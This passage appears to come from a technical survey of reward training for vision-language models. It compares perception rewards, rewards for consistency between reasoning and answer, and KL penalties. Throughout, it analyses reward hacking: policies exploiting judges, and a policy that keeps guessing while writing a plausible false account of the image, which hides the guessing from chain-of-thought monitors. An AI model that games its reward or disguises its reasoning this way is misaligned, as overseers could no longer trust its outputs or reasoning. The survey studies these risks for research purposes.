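Zhang and colleagues argue against rewarding free-form descriptions because the score for a long, loose text depends heavily on its phrasing, which invites reward hacking. Their method, PEARL, instead uses a checklist of short questions, which GPT-4.1 writes for each training problem from the problem and its answer. For the rainfall chart, the checklist might include questions about the heights of the grey and blue bars, and a rule can check the replies.

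The policy answers the whole checklist five times, without any reasoning. The reward for each attempt is the share of correct replies, and R̄ is the average over the five attempts. PEARL uses these results in three ways:

- The policy trains on its checklist replies with GRPO, and this part of the objective has a weight of 0.1.
- If R̄ is zero, training skips the main problem. Zhang and colleagues call this a fidelity gate.
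- If R̄ is above zero, the policy attempts the main problem, and each rollout's advantage becomes (advantage) × min(R̄, 0.5).

With two questions and five attempts, the policy gives ten replies about the rainfall chart. If all ten are wrong, it doesn't attempt the problem. If one is right, R̄ is 0.1, and a rollout with an advantage of +1 gets +0.1. If anywhere from five to ten are right, the same rollout gets +0.5. One correct reply in ten is therefore enough for the policy to attempt the problem, which is a much weaker condition than Zhang and colleagues suggest when they describe PEARL as letting the model learn to reason only when it has proven that it can see correctly.

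The multiplier also depends on the problem, not the individual answer. If "45 less 30 is 15" and "55 less 40 is 15" are rollouts for the same chart, they have the same advantage, and PEARL scales both by the same factor. PEARL trains the policy to read bars when a question asks about them and gives more weight to charts that the policy reads well, but it does not check what the policy writes about the bars while reasoning.

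Zhang and colleagues trained on ViRL39K, a public collection of visual reasoning problems. The scores are averages over six visual math and logic benchmarks.

| Model | Before reward training | GRPO with answer reward | PEARL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 31.8 | 34.8 | 39.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 40.1 | 44.2 | 47.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 52.6 | 54.6 | 56.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 62.0 | 61.1 | 63.5 |

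Ordinary GRPO made Qwen3-VL, the strongest of the four models, slightly worse, while PEARL improved it. The training settings limited answers to 2,048 tokens, which Zhang and colleagues consider strict for such a model, so better settings might have helped ordinary GRPO too.

They also added the parts of PEARL to the 7-billion-parameter run in stages. The checklist reward raised the average from 44.2 to 45.8. A new rule for filtering problems, together with removing the KL penalty, raised it to 46.7 but made the updates more volatile. The gate and the multiplier raised it to 47.9.

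Zhang and colleagues isolated the perception reward better in another test by setting its weight to zero. The average was 44.8, barely above ordinary GRPO. The gate and the multiplier presumably stayed in place, so they seem to achieve little unless the policy also trains on the checklist. Too much weight also hurt the average, which was 45.2 at a weight of 1.

A checklist covers only what its author put on it. Zhang and colleagues anticipated this objection and built a denser checklist by having a model describe each image in detail and then write questions about the description. The policy trained on the denser checklist averaged 45.5, compared with 47.9 for the original. They conclude that questions close to the problem matter more than broad coverage. This answers the objection for benchmark scores, but the scores are weak evidence about semantic drift, because a policy that has started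 calling blue bars green can still correctly answer a question about a bar's height.

Tian and colleagues put their questions inside the reasoning. For their method, VAPO, GPT-5 writes true and false claims about each image without knowing the question. The software cuts each rollout at 20 random points, adds a claim at each cut and records whether the policy judges it correctly. Later cuts count for more, since perception tends to fade as the reasoning goes on. The rollout's reward is

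answer reward + format reward + 0.1 × (weighted share of claims judged correctly)

where the last term applies only if the answer is right. Without this condition, a policy could raise its perception score by hardly reasoning at all.

This reward can separate rollouts for the same question, unlike PEARL's multiplier. If two correct rollouts score 0.9 on the claims and two others score 0.7, their rewards differ by 0.02, but GRPO magnifies the gap into advantages of +1 and −1. VAPO's 7-billion-parameter model averaged 63.1 on four general benchmarks, while Vision-R1, the best earlier model in the comparison, averaged 59.9.

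The perception score fell sharply early in VAPO's training, then recovered. Tian and colleagues suggest that the accuracy and format rewards dominated at first and led the policy to ignore the image. If so, the drop is more direct evidence than their tests on finished models that reward training can weaken a model's use of the image.

### Marking false statements about the image

In *Improving Vision-language Models with Perception-centric Process Reward Models*, Min, Zhou and colleagues (2026) check the statements the policy makes before its final answer. Their process reward model, Perceval, receives the image, the question and the policy's response. It compares each claim about the image with the image and lists the exact strings it classifies as false.

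Perceval learned mostly from visual search questions, which ask about small objects in large images. An open model such as Qwen2.5-VL-7B wrote responses to these questions, including genuine mistakes, and a stronger model such as Gemini 2.5 Pro marked the false claims. During reward training, Perceval's list changes the advantage of individual tokens:

advantage of a flagged token = A − α × |A|

Here A is the rollout's ordinary advantage and α, set to 0.1, is the penalty strength. Tokens outside the flagged strings keep the advantage A.

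| Token | In a rollout with A = +1 | In a rollout with A = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Not flagged | +1 | −1 |
| Flagged as false | +0.9 | −1.1 |

In "55 less 40 is 15", an accurate Perceval would flag the two misreadings, and their tokens would get +0.9 instead of +1. Training would still reinforce them, but slightly less than correct readings, which would give the correct "45" a small advantage over "55" at the same place in the sentence. A flagged token in a successful rollout can get no lower than zero, even with α at its maximum of 1. If every rollout in a group gets the same reward, A is zero and so is the penalty, however many false claims the responses contain.

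Min and colleagues varied the penalty while training a 3-billion-parameter model. The first row is ordinary GRPO.

| α | V* (visual search) | RealWorldQA | MathVision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.1 | 62.2 | 23.4 |
| 0.03 | 81.7 | 63.1 | 22.7 |
| 0.1 | 83.2 | 64.9 | 26.3 |
| 0.3 | 78.5 | 61.8 | 22.0 |

A moderate penalty helped on all three tests, but a stronger one did worse than no penalty. Min and colleagues explain that a flagged string also contains harmless words, such as articles and prepositions, which a strong penalty suppresses along with the error. The differences are small. On V*, which has 191 images, the rise from 80.1% to 83.2% is six more correct answers.

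At 7 billion parameters, the method raised the model's score on V* from 84.3% to 86.4% and on MathVision from 28.0% to 30.9%, but its score on a chart test fell from 85.2% to 84.4%. Training used Perceval only for perception questions and ordinary GRPO for the rest, so the improvement in mathematics at both model sizes suggests that better perception carries over to other tasks.

Min and colleagues also address the concern that the policy will learn to exploit Perceval. They argue that a penalty on particular words is harder to exploit than a single score for the whole response. As evidence, they show that the share of responses Perceval flags falls early in training and then levels off. They take this as a good sign because a continuing fall would suggest that the policy was exploiting Perceval.

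The curve is weak evidence because it comes from Perceval itself. It would have the same shape if the policy had learned to avoid some of Perceval's flags and could avoid no more. It would also have that shape if the policy had learned to make fewer claims about the image, since a response without visual claims contains nothing to flag. A second judge or a sample of human ratings could tell these cases apart.

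There is better evidence that the flags are informative. After training, Min and colleagues used Perceval to cut a response off just before its first flagged claim, then had the policy continue from there. With up to 16 rounds of this, the 3-billion-parameter model reached 89.5% on V*, compared with 85.9% for a majority vote over 16 responses.

### Rewarding the fall in uncertainty

Hou, Li and colleagues, in *VES-RFT*, do not check any statement. They compare how uncertain the policy is about its answer with the image and without it, and they reward the reduction that the image brings. For a yes-or-no question, the uncertainty in bits is the entropy

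H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

where p is the probability of "yes". It is 1 bit when p is 50% and zero when the policy is certain.

For example, without the image, the policy answers "yes" to "Is there a bicycle in the image?" with a probability of 50%, so H is 1 bit. With the image, the probability is 90% and H is 0.47 bits, so the image has removed 0.53 bits. The table gives three other cases.

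| "Yes" without the image | "Yes" with the image | Fall in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 0.53 bits |
| 50% | 10% | 0.53 bits |
| 80% | 90% | 0.25 bits |
| 90% | 10% | 0 bits |

The first two rows show why the reward must also require accuracy. If the picture does contain a bicycle, the policy in the second row has become confident of the wrong answer, but its uncertainty has fallen just as much. *Supplementary Materials for VES-RFT* acknowledges that the entropy signal does not guarantee factual correctness, and gives the full reward as

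reward = accuracy reward + λ × entropy reward

with λ set to 1 in the main experiments. For a yes-or-no question, the accuracy reward is 1 for the correct answer and 0 otherwise.

Accuracy does not fix every problem in the table. A policy in the third row could move to the first by becoming less certain without the image, which would double its entropy reward even though it used the image no better than before. In the last row, the image completely reverses the policy's expectation, which shows a very strong dependence on it, yet the policy's uncertainty stays the same.

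Under GRPO, the plain fall in entropy would also cancel out for the bicycle question, because it depends on the policy's probabilities and not on which answer the policy draws. Two rollouts that answer "yes" and "no" would get 1.53 and 0.53. GRPO uses only the difference between them, which is exactly the accuracy reward. Hou and colleagues use a reshaped version of the entropy gap. For it to affect training on questions like this, the reshaping would have to make it depend on the answer.

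Captions avoid this problem because the entropy calculation uses the probabilities along each caption, so the result differs between rollouts. The accuracy reward for a caption covers 80 kinds of object. It starts at 1 and falls as the share of mentioned objects that are absent from the image rises. A caption that names none of the 80 would presumably get the full accuracy reward, but Hou and colleagues also report how many of the objects in the image the captions mention, which would reveal captions that do this.

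On POPE, a test of whether a named object is present, accuracy rose from 82.0% to 87.0% with LLaVA-1.5-7B and from 84.8% to 88.9% with Qwen2.5-VL-7B. On blurred and partly covered images, it rose from 70.3% to 75.8% and from 74.3% to 77.4%, respectively. These figures compare the trained models with the originals, so they don't separate the effect of the entropy reward from that of the accuracy reward.

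Using the same checker for training and evaluation can hide reward hacking, although the supplement presents it as a protection. If a captioning policy learned to exploit the checker's list of object names, its evaluation score would rise too. An independent judge would better show whether the captions had become more accurate.

### Results from outside each team

Nearly all the results for these methods come from the groups that proposed them. All five methods, including VAPO, were used to train Qwen models, and the only models from outside that family were MiMo-VL for Vision-SR1 and LLaVA for VES-RFT. Li and colleagues also warn that reward training can raise scores on visual mathematics by adjusting the language side of the model, without improving perception.

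Zhang and colleagues, who proposed a rival method, included Vision-SR1 in their comparison on mathematics and logic. At 3 billion parameters it averaged 37.2, above ordinary GRPO at 34.8, but at 7 billion it averaged 42.1, below GRPO at 44.2. Li and colleagues had designed their training data for a broader range of tasks, so these benchmarks may not suit their method. Still, Vision-SR1's advantage over an answer-only reward did not hold on these benchmarks at the larger size.

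The designs also differ in which false statements they could catch. In the earlier example of semantic drift, a policy called the blue bar green but gave the right heights and the right answer. Vision-SR1 would give the description full reward, because the second pass can still work out 15. PEARL and VAPO would catch the error only if one of their questions or claims concerned the bar's colour, and then only in the policy's reply to it. The accuracy checks in VES-RFT concern whether objects are present. Only Perceval compares the policy's words with the picture, so it could flag "green". Whether it would do so depends on how well it distinguishes colours, and it was trained on another model's labels. Besides missing errors, unreliable checks on visual evidence can increase reward hacking, according to experiments that compare rewards.

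## The case for rewarding agreement between reasoning and answer

A policy can describe the picture correctly and still write reasoning that contradicts its answer. Suppose the question about the rainfall chart is which year was wetter. In one rollout, the policy writes that the grey bar reaches 30 and the blue bar 45, "so 2020 was wetter", and then answers "2021". The answer is right, so an outcome reward reinforces the false conclusion too. If enough rollouts like this are rewarded, readers can no longer use the reasoning to understand why the model answered as it did.

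Some researchers therefore want to reward rollouts whose reasoning supports the answer. Unlike rewards for perception, this reward doesn't require a list of facts about each image.

### Planted captions and planted reasoning

Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, measured how consistent models' reasoning is with their answers. They tested five open models that other groups had trained from Qwen2.5-VL-7B with reinforcement learning, using questions about the number and position of objects. One test added a false caption to the prompt, such as one giving the wrong number of chairs. In another, the researchers wrote the start of the model's reasoning so that it asserted a wrong answer, then let the model continue.

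Both changes lowered accuracy substantially. With planted reasoning, the probability that VLAA-Thinker and Vision-R1 gave to the correct option fell close to zero. Adding a few words of doubt, such as "but I think", restored much of it. True captions raised accuracy, and a disclaimer after a true caption lowered it again, so the models followed the text whether it helped or hurt their accuracy. Adding an "I'm not sure" option tended to lower accuracy further, which suggests that the text had misled the models and not just made them uncertain.

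Other models resisted the planted reasoning, but their answers did not always match their own reasoning. SpaceR, for example, often answered correctly after reasoning toward a different answer. To measure this, Zhao and colleagues had a language model judge whether the conclusion of the reasoning matched the answer. Two other judge models agreed with the first on 89% to 94% of examples, depending on the benchmark. The models that best resisted the planted reasoning were also the least consistent, even on questions without it.

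The planted-reasoning test is harsh because only a model that writes out its correction does well on both measures. A model that follows the false opening gets the answer wrong, and one that silently overrides it counts as inconsistent. Closed models such as o3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro came closer to doing well on both, with smaller losses of accuracy and more consistent reasoning. The comparison is rough because the experimenters could only ask these models to begin with the false reasoning, not write it for them. The closed models also made mistakes. In one case, a false caption mentioned a bucket, and the model reinterpreted a cooler in the picture as the "bucket" in its reasoning.

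The five open models often didn't need their reasoning. When Zhao and colleagues suppressed it, no model's accuracy on CV-Bench, a test of counting and spatial relations, changed by more than about 1.5 points. SpaceR's accuracy on multi-step questions rose from 54.4% to 60.5%, although that test has only about 310 questions. False reasoning could still lead some of the models to wrong answers.

### What happened during training

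To test whether reward training causes the inconsistency, Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with GRPO on about 47,000 spatial and counting questions, adding geometry problems in some runs. The reward depended only on the format and the final answer. During training, accuracy rose and consistency generally fell, including on ordinary questions. Results sometimes varied more between random seeds than between training datasets, so the direction of the change is better established than its size.

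In a further run meant to train this weakness away, 40% of the spatial and counting questions came with a caption or the opening of a line of reasoning, half of them true and half false. The trained policy was nearly as accurate with false captions as without them. Its resistance to planted reasoning improved less, and its consistency still declined.

Finally, they gave credit only when the answer was correct and the reasoning agreed with it. This preserved consistency, but combined with the planted text, it made training collapse onto a shortcut in which the policy followed the true captions and true openings. A policy that copies a caption will usually write reasoning that matches its answer, and whenever the caption is true, it earns the full reward without using the image. A reward for agreement therefore needs something else to tie the reasoning to the image.

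### Finding the object a person needs

Sun, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Thoughts with Answers*, propose a reward that ties the reasoning to the correct answer instead. Their task is visual intention grounding, in which the model receives a picture from a head-mounted camera and a sentence about what the wearer wants to do, and must draw a box around an object that would help. If the wearer needs something to hold soapy water while rinsing dishes, the object might be a bucket. Half of the test requests are uncommon, such as needing a boost to change a light bulb, for which the answer is a chair.

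The policy writes its reasoning, then an answer containing a bounding box and a name for the object. The usual reward is the overlap between the predicted box and the correct one, so two rollouts with the same box earn the same reward even if one reasons about a bucket and the other about a sponge. Sun and colleagues call the mismatch between reasoning and answer "thinking drift". In their examples, a policy trained with the overlap reward boxed a tray but described a bucket, and boxed scissors but described a knife.

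To measure the drift, researchers rebuilt an earlier method, UniVG-R1, and tested the model on 10,000 requests before and after 500 steps of training with the overlap reward.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct box | 61.4% | 62.7% |
| Correct box with the wrong name | 4.0% | 5.0% |
| Wrong names as a share of correct boxes | 6.5% | 7.9% |

Training corrected 539 wrong boxes, but 85 of these (15.8%) came with a wrong name. The paper stresses that this is 2.4 times the earlier rate of 6.5%. But the model had previously failed these 539 requests, so they are probably harder to name as well. The rise from 6.5% to 7.9% is a fairer measure of the harm, and it is statistically significant.

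These figures also measure something narrower than the term "thinking drift" suggests. Sun and colleagues used the name in the answer as a stand-in for the object in the reasoning and did not judge the reasoning itself, so the table shows only disagreement between two parts of the answer. Zhao and colleagues offer more direct evidence on this point because their judges read the reasoning.

### Scoring reasoning by the correct answer's probability

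Sun and colleagues' method, Rita, keeps the reasoning from each rollout, replaces the policy's answer with the correct one, and computes how probable the policy finds it:

thinking reward T = average of π(token | image, request, reasoning, earlier answer tokens)

T is an average over the tokens of the correct answer, which is the same for every rollout in a group, so differences in T come only from the reasoning. Nobody has to write or label any reasoning.

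T takes no account of the answer the policy actually gave, so Rita adds a second term:

consistency reward = (overlap − 0.1) × T

The total reward is the sum of the overlap, the consistency reward, a format reward and T, with equal weights. The next table applies the formula to four invented rollouts for the soapy-water request, leaving out the format reward, which is the same for all four.

| Object in the reasoning | Overlap | T | Consistency reward | Total | Advantage |
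|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bucket | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.63 | 2.33 | +1.39 |
| Sponge | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 1.65 | +0.46 |
| Bucket | 0 | 0.9 | −0.09 | 0.81 | −0.68 |
| Sponge | 0 | 0.5 | −0.05 | 0.45 | −1.17 |

With the overlap reward alone, the first two rollouts would both get an advantage of +1. Rita still reinforces the sponge reasoning that precedes a correct box, but only a third as strongly as the bucket reasoning.

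Sun and colleagues describe the negative value in the third row as a penalty for good reasoning followed by a bad box, but the penalty is smaller than the thinking reward for the same reasoning. The two terms sum to T × (0.9 + overlap), so more supportive reasoning always raises the total. In effect, the consistency term makes good reasoning worth more when the box is also good.

The example's gap between 0.9 and 0.5 is larger than should be expected in practice, because T averages over every token of the answer, including brackets and field names that the policy predicts with near certainty whatever the reasoning. If an answer has 20 tokens and the reasoning only raises the probability of one of them, the object's name, from 0.1 to 0.9, T rises by 0.04. Reasoning that also describes where the object is could raise T further by making the coordinates more probable.

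### Choosing the training examples

Rita trains on only 5% of the data used for the earlier supervised stage. The policy attempts each request eight times, and the software discards those where no attempt produces a correct box. It then draws hard, medium and easy requests in the ratio 1:6:3, favouring those whose rewards vary most between attempts.

Training only on failed requests lowered the share of correct boxes from 61.7% to 60.8% after 500 steps, although some developers of reasoning models prefer problems that the model has not yet solved. Many of the failed requests produced no overlap in most attempts, so they offered few successes to reinforce. A random selection reached 64.5%, and Rita's filter did best of the five selection methods tested.

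### Rita's results

With all its components, the 3-billion-parameter version drew a correct box for 65.2% of requests, compared with 60.4% after supervised training alone. At 7 billion parameters, the share rose from 64.5% to 66.6%. UniVG-R1, which also learns from reasoning written by a larger model, reached 62.7% at the smaller size, although its boxes overlapped the correct ones slightly better on average.

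The ablations show what each reward contributed at the smaller size. All four runs include the overlap reward.

| Added reward | Correct name, ordinary requests | Correct name, uncommon requests | Correct box and name, ordinary | Correct box and name, uncommon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 71.5% | 61.4% | 54.4% |
| Consistency only | 83.1% | 70.9% | 61.2% | 54.0% |
| Thinking only | 85.1% | 73.7% | 62.3% | 55.6% |
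| Both | 86.6% | 75.0% | 63.7% | 56.5% |

The consistency reward helped only when combined with the thinking reward. Another ablation changed the thinking reward to score the policy's own answer instead of the correct one. This lowered the share of correct names on ordinary requests by 0.6 points compared with overlap training, while scoring the correct answer raised it by 1.4 points. A policy's reasoning and answer can agree on the wrong object, so training must reward correctness as well as agreement.

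It is less clear how much Rita reduced the drift it was designed to fix. The drift rate is the share of answers with a correct box minus the share with both a correct box and a correct name. For the finished 3-billion-parameter model, it is 4.2% on ordinary requests and 5.9% on uncommon ones, or about 5% overall. UniVG-R1 ended at the same level after training on overlap alone. The two models started from different supervised training, so their final rates aren't strictly comparable. The trends within each run favour Rita more, since its drift fell from 6.0% after 100 steps to about 5% after 500, while UniVG-R1's rose from 4.0% to 5.0%.

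These are changes of about one percentage point. Raising the 0.1 in the consistency reward to 0.5 changed the final scores by up to 1.1 points, and which setting scored higher depended on when training stopped. On a new set of pictures, the 3-billion-parameter Rita scored one point higher than the overlap-only model at naming the object. Repeated runs would show whether differences this small are reliable.

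Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the reward does not ensure the reasoning uses specific evidence in the scene. Reasoning that reaches "bucket" because people usually wash things in buckets can raise T as much as reasoning that locates the bucket in the picture. They suggest making a future reward depend on visual evidence by masking the image according to what the reasoning mentions.

### An earlier design for video

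Chen, Ge and colleagues (2025) had already used answer probabilities to reward consistency between reasoning and answer in *GRPO-CARE*. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to choose the camera wearer's next action from first-person videos. After ordinary GRPO, the reasoning sufficiently supported the answer in only 57.9% of cases, as rated by GPT-4.1. In one golf video, the reasoning suggested moving the ball to the tee, but the answer was to hit the ball with the club.

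The method keeps a second copy of the policy, which moves 0.5% of the way towards the current policy every ten steps. For each sufficiently accurate rollout, this copy computes the probability of the policy's answer given the reasoning. The rollout earns a bonus of 0.5 if that probability is no more than 0.01 below the average for the accurate rollouts in its group. Probabilities above 0.95 count as 0.95, so the policy gains nothing from raising them further.

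Suppose four rollouts are all correct, and the copy gives their answers probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6. The threshold is 0.74, so the first two receive the bonus and have advantages of +1, while the other two have advantages of −1. The group would have had no effect on the policy without the bonus, but now training discourages correct answers whose reasoning gives them weaker support.

Rita uses the policy itself to score the reasoning in every rollout. GRPO-CARE uses a scorer that changes more slowly and gives a fixed bonus only to successful rollouts. Excluding wrong answers avoids the problem that Sun and colleagues found when they scored the policy's own answers. GRPO-CARE also drops the KL penalty, which Rita keeps.

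| Training | Accuracy, familiar kitchens | Accuracy, new tasks and places | Reasoning supports answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 52.3% | 46.7% | 57.9% |
| GRPO without it | 55.4% | 51.3% | 70.0% |
| Bonus proportional to probability | 56.6% | 50.6% | 80.3% |
| Bonus if the copy reaches the right answer from the reasoning | 55.2% | 49.4% | 86.4% |
| GRPO-CARE | 57.0% | 53.4% | 82.4% |

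Removing the KL penalty produced about half of the gain in consistency. Chen and colleagues explain that the penalty falls mainly on the reasoning, which is much longer than the answer, and keeps the policy from finding better ways to connect the two. The last two rows show that higher consistency does not always bring higher accuracy. Having the copy answer again from the reasoning gave the highest consistency but lower accuracy, which the paper attributes to random variation in the copy's answers.

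The consistency figures are stronger evidence than Rita's because the gain is much larger and because GPT-4.1, which played no part in the reward, judged the reasoning itself. They still don't show that the reasoning caused the answer.

### Reasoning as evidence for overseers

Opponents of such rewards want to keep written reasoning out of the reward because developers use that reasoning to detect misconduct. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* argues that monitoring reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone, but reports concern that changes in training could destroy this advantage. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that a model that writes down its intention to cheat is easier to monitor than one that does not. OpenAI has since proposed making reliable monitoring the first condition for building more powerful systems, according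 to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

Suppose a policy can't read the rainfall chart but guesses the answer from a hint in the question, and its reasoning shows this. If a grader reads the reasoning and lowers the reward, the policy can recover the lost reward by learning to read the bars, or by continuing to guess and writing a plausible account of them. Training can reinforce either change because both raise the reward, but the second removes the evidence an overseer needs to detect the guessing.

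OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, gives guidelines for what to document before further reward training of advanced models. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that, under these guidelines, automated graders should not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that models don't learn to evade monitoring.

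The evidence of harm is limited so far. During some of the training of recent OpenAI models, graders accidentally saw the models' reasoning. OpenAI found no clear evidence that this reduced monitorability, according to its announcement, reproduced in CommunityOne's *Accidental CoT Grading Analysis*. Redwood Research mostly agreed with the analysis in its outside review, *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*. But the accidental exposure was limited, and a reward that deliberately targets reasoning in every rollout would apply much more pressure.

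Hiding the reasoning from graders doesn't entirely remove the pressure either, because rewarding the answer also shapes the reasoning. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) found that reinforcement learning can increase a model's control over its written reasoning. They treat this control as an imperfect sign that the reasoning will be harder to monitor.

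### Whether answer probabilities avoid the problem

A reward based on answer probability avoids part of the objection because no grader checks the reasoning for forbidden thoughts or favors a particular style. Reasoning that openly describes a shortcut earns the same reward as other reasoning that makes the correct answer equally probable.

An honest admission of uncertainty may well make the answer less probable. "I can't make out the object, but it may be a bucket" would probably give "bucket" a lower probability than "The bucket will hold the water". Rita would then favour the second sentence even if the policy was guessing both times. Expressions of doubt are useful to an overseer, but they could disappear from the reasoning even if no grader objected to them.

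Rita creates another risk by using the policy to score its own reasoning, much as the early speakers trained with listeners that learned alongside them. Some wording could raise the policy's probability of the right answer while meaning little to a person. The copy in GRPO-CARE changes more slowly but follows the same policy. GRPO-CARE's results give some reassurance, since GPT-4.1, a separate model, also rated the reasoning as more supportive of the answers, which would be unlikely if the policy had learned a private code.

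Reasoning can be readable and support the answer but still misdescribe how the model reached it. Zhao and colleagues distinguish reasoning that agrees with the answer from reasoning that accurately reports the model's internal process, and they measure only agreement. They warn that a policy can reshape its reasoning, like any other output, to earn reward. A consistency reward could therefore produce coherent arguments for answers that the policy reached in some other way.

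Neither the Rita paper nor the GRPO-CARE paper tests whether its reward makes reasoning less reliable for overseers. To test this, researchers could train two policies, one with the probability reward and one without, and show both the misleading captions from Zhao and colleagues. They could then take the answers that followed a caption and count how often the reasoning cited the caption as a basis for the answer.

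## The case for restraining the model instead of improving the reward

Verifiers can accept vague answers, reward models can score an answer's wording instead of its truth, and rewards for perception or consistency cover only part of what a model writes. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) assumes that a reward learned from data always contains some error. If so, it may be safer to limit how far training can move the model. The model can already describe pictures in ordinary English before reward training, so a policy that stays close to the original model should keep most of that ability even when the reward is wrong.

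The KL penalty is the usual way to keep the policy close to the reference model. The amount of protection depends on the penalty's coefficient β, and the effect can be calculated exactly for a simple case.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

Training with the penalty maximises the average reward minus β times the KL distance from the reference model. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one answer to another brings no gain. This is true only if the quantity

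r(y) − β log [ π(y) / π_ref(y) ]

is the same for every answer y, where r(y) is the reward. (The image and question are left out to keep the formula short.) Solving for π gives the best possible policy:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is the sum of π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) over all answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Kwa and colleagues derive the same form and call it an exponential tilting of the original distribution.

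Suppose the reference model describes the rainfall chart faithfully with probability 0.999, and a judge gives that description a reward of 0.5. With probability 0.001, the model writes an exploit, a false description that the judge overrates by giving it a reward of 1.

| β | Faithful: 0.999 × exp(0.5/β) | Exploit: 0.001 × exp(1/β) | Exploit's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 12.2 | 0.15 | 1% |
| 0.1 | 148 | 22 | 13% |
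| 0.05 | 22,004 | 485,165 | 96% |

Halving the KL coefficient β from 0.1 to 0.05 turns an occasional exploit of the judge into the policy's normal behaviour. With the coefficient of 0.04 from *DeepSeekMath*, the exploit would appear in 99.6% of outputs. To choose a safe β, a developer would have to know how rare the exploit is and how much the judge overrates it, and could use that knowledge to correct the judge instead.

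A real run may stop well short of this optimum. With groups of eight rollouts, fewer than 1% of groups would contain the exploit at first, so a short run might rarely reinforce it. But when the exploit does appear, GRPO amplifies its advantage by dividing rewards by their standard deviation. If one rollout in eight is the exploit, the reward gap of 0.5 becomes an advantage gap of about 3, and the same β restrains the policy much less.

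Freezing the model sets a firmer limit. In the 2020 picture game, people understood the speaker best when the reward was used only to choose among 20 captions from a frozen captioner. Choosing one of 20 samples can make a caption at most 20 times as likely as it was under the frozen model, so the exploit's share could not exceed 2%, however highly the judge rated it. The same limit applies to good answers that the frozen model rarely produces.

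### Changes of wording and changes of meaning

The KL penalty depends only on probabilities, so it measures changes in the words a model uses, not their meaning. Suppose the reference model outputs "blue" for the 2021 bar in a chart 90% of the time, "navy" 5% and "green" 5%. After training, one policy outputs "navy" 90% of the time and "blue" 5%, while another outputs "green" 90% of the time and "blue" 5%. The KL distance is 2.46 in both cases, although the first policy has switched to a near-synonym and the second has the colour wrong.

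A harmless change of style can produce an even larger distance. If the policy raises the probability of a stylistic choice from 50% to 60% at 150 places in a long answer, the distance is about 3.0. A penalty on this distance may therefore suppress useful changes to the policy's reasoning before it removes one false colour word. Chen and colleagues gave a similar explanation for why GRPO-CARE did better without the penalty.

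The penalty does lower the score for semantic drift. If a false word earns no extra reward, as with the invented green bar, even a small penalty should favour the old word, but if the false word earns more, as "swordman" did with an executor that built spearmen, the outcome depends on β. In the 2020 picture game, the penalty only partly prevented drift.

### Errors in the reward, and how large they get

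Developers often justify the penalty with a 2022 result on *over-optimisation* by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton. As Kwa and colleagues summarise it, when a policy trained on an imperfect reward moves too far from its starting point, its performance by the true standard begins to fall. On this view, the penalty keeps the policy in a safe region near the reference model.

Kwa and colleagues show that the safe region may not exist. They write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true value of an answer and X is the error. The result depends on the tail of the distribution, meaning how quickly very large values become rare. They become rare at least exponentially fast in a light-tailed distribution and more slowly in a heavy-tailed one.

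Suppose a policy raises the total probability of rewards above a threshold t to 1/t. This adds at least about 1 to the average reward, because one answer in t now has a reward of at least t. The table gives the KL distance for a heavy tail, in which rewards above t originally occur with probability 1/t³, and for a light tail, in which that probability is e^−t.

| Threshold t | KL distance, heavy tail | KL distance, light tail |
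|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.08 | 0.94 |
| 10,000 | 0.002 | 1.00 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00003 | 1.00 |

Kwa and colleagues prove that for any heavy-tailed reward, some policy achieves an arbitrarily high average reward at an arbitrarily small KL distance from the reference model. If the heavy tail comes from error in the reward, nearly all of that reward is false, and the policy is no better than the reference model. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

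The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open text reward models and found mostly light ones. They also searched for token sequences that one of the models, Starling 7B-alpha, scores too highly. The best sequence they found was so improbable that using it in 1% of answers would require a KL distance of 13 and raise the average reward by less than 0.03.

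If the error is light-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, weakening the penalty makes the average true value grow without limit. However, Gao and his coauthors saw true performance fall. Kwa and colleagues suggest that error and value are not independent in practice. In their example, errors occur only among answers of middling quality, so the highest scores go to overrated middling answers instead of good ones, even though every tail is light and the errors average zero at each level of quality.

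Vision-language training often avoids the catastrophic case, because a verifier that returns a number between 0 and 1 cannot produce extreme scores. Scores from a Bradley-Terry reward model are unbounded. GRPO limits the effect of extreme scores, since no rollout in a group of eight can have an advantage above 2.65, but it still reinforces the overrated rollout at every update. The exploit in the chart example received a reward of only 1, so limiting rewards does not eliminate ordinary reward hacking.

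### The GLM team's decision to drop the penalty

The GLM developers tried the KL penalty on vision-language models and dropped it. *GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* reports that the KL distance usually rises faster during reward training in these models than in text-only ones, but that a penalty strong enough to suppress the rise noticeably limited what the models learned.

The team reports this without figures and does not explain the faster rise. Policies could be learning better ways to use images, their words could be drifting away from the images, or both. The KL distance would be the same in each case. Comparing the policy's statements with the images at matched KL distances could separate these causes.

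The value of the penalty probably depends on the reward. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) trained the same small text models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with two rewards. One reward came from a rule that checked the answer and the format. The other came from a small language model that judged correctness, given the true answer. Performance was measured as accuracy on test problems.

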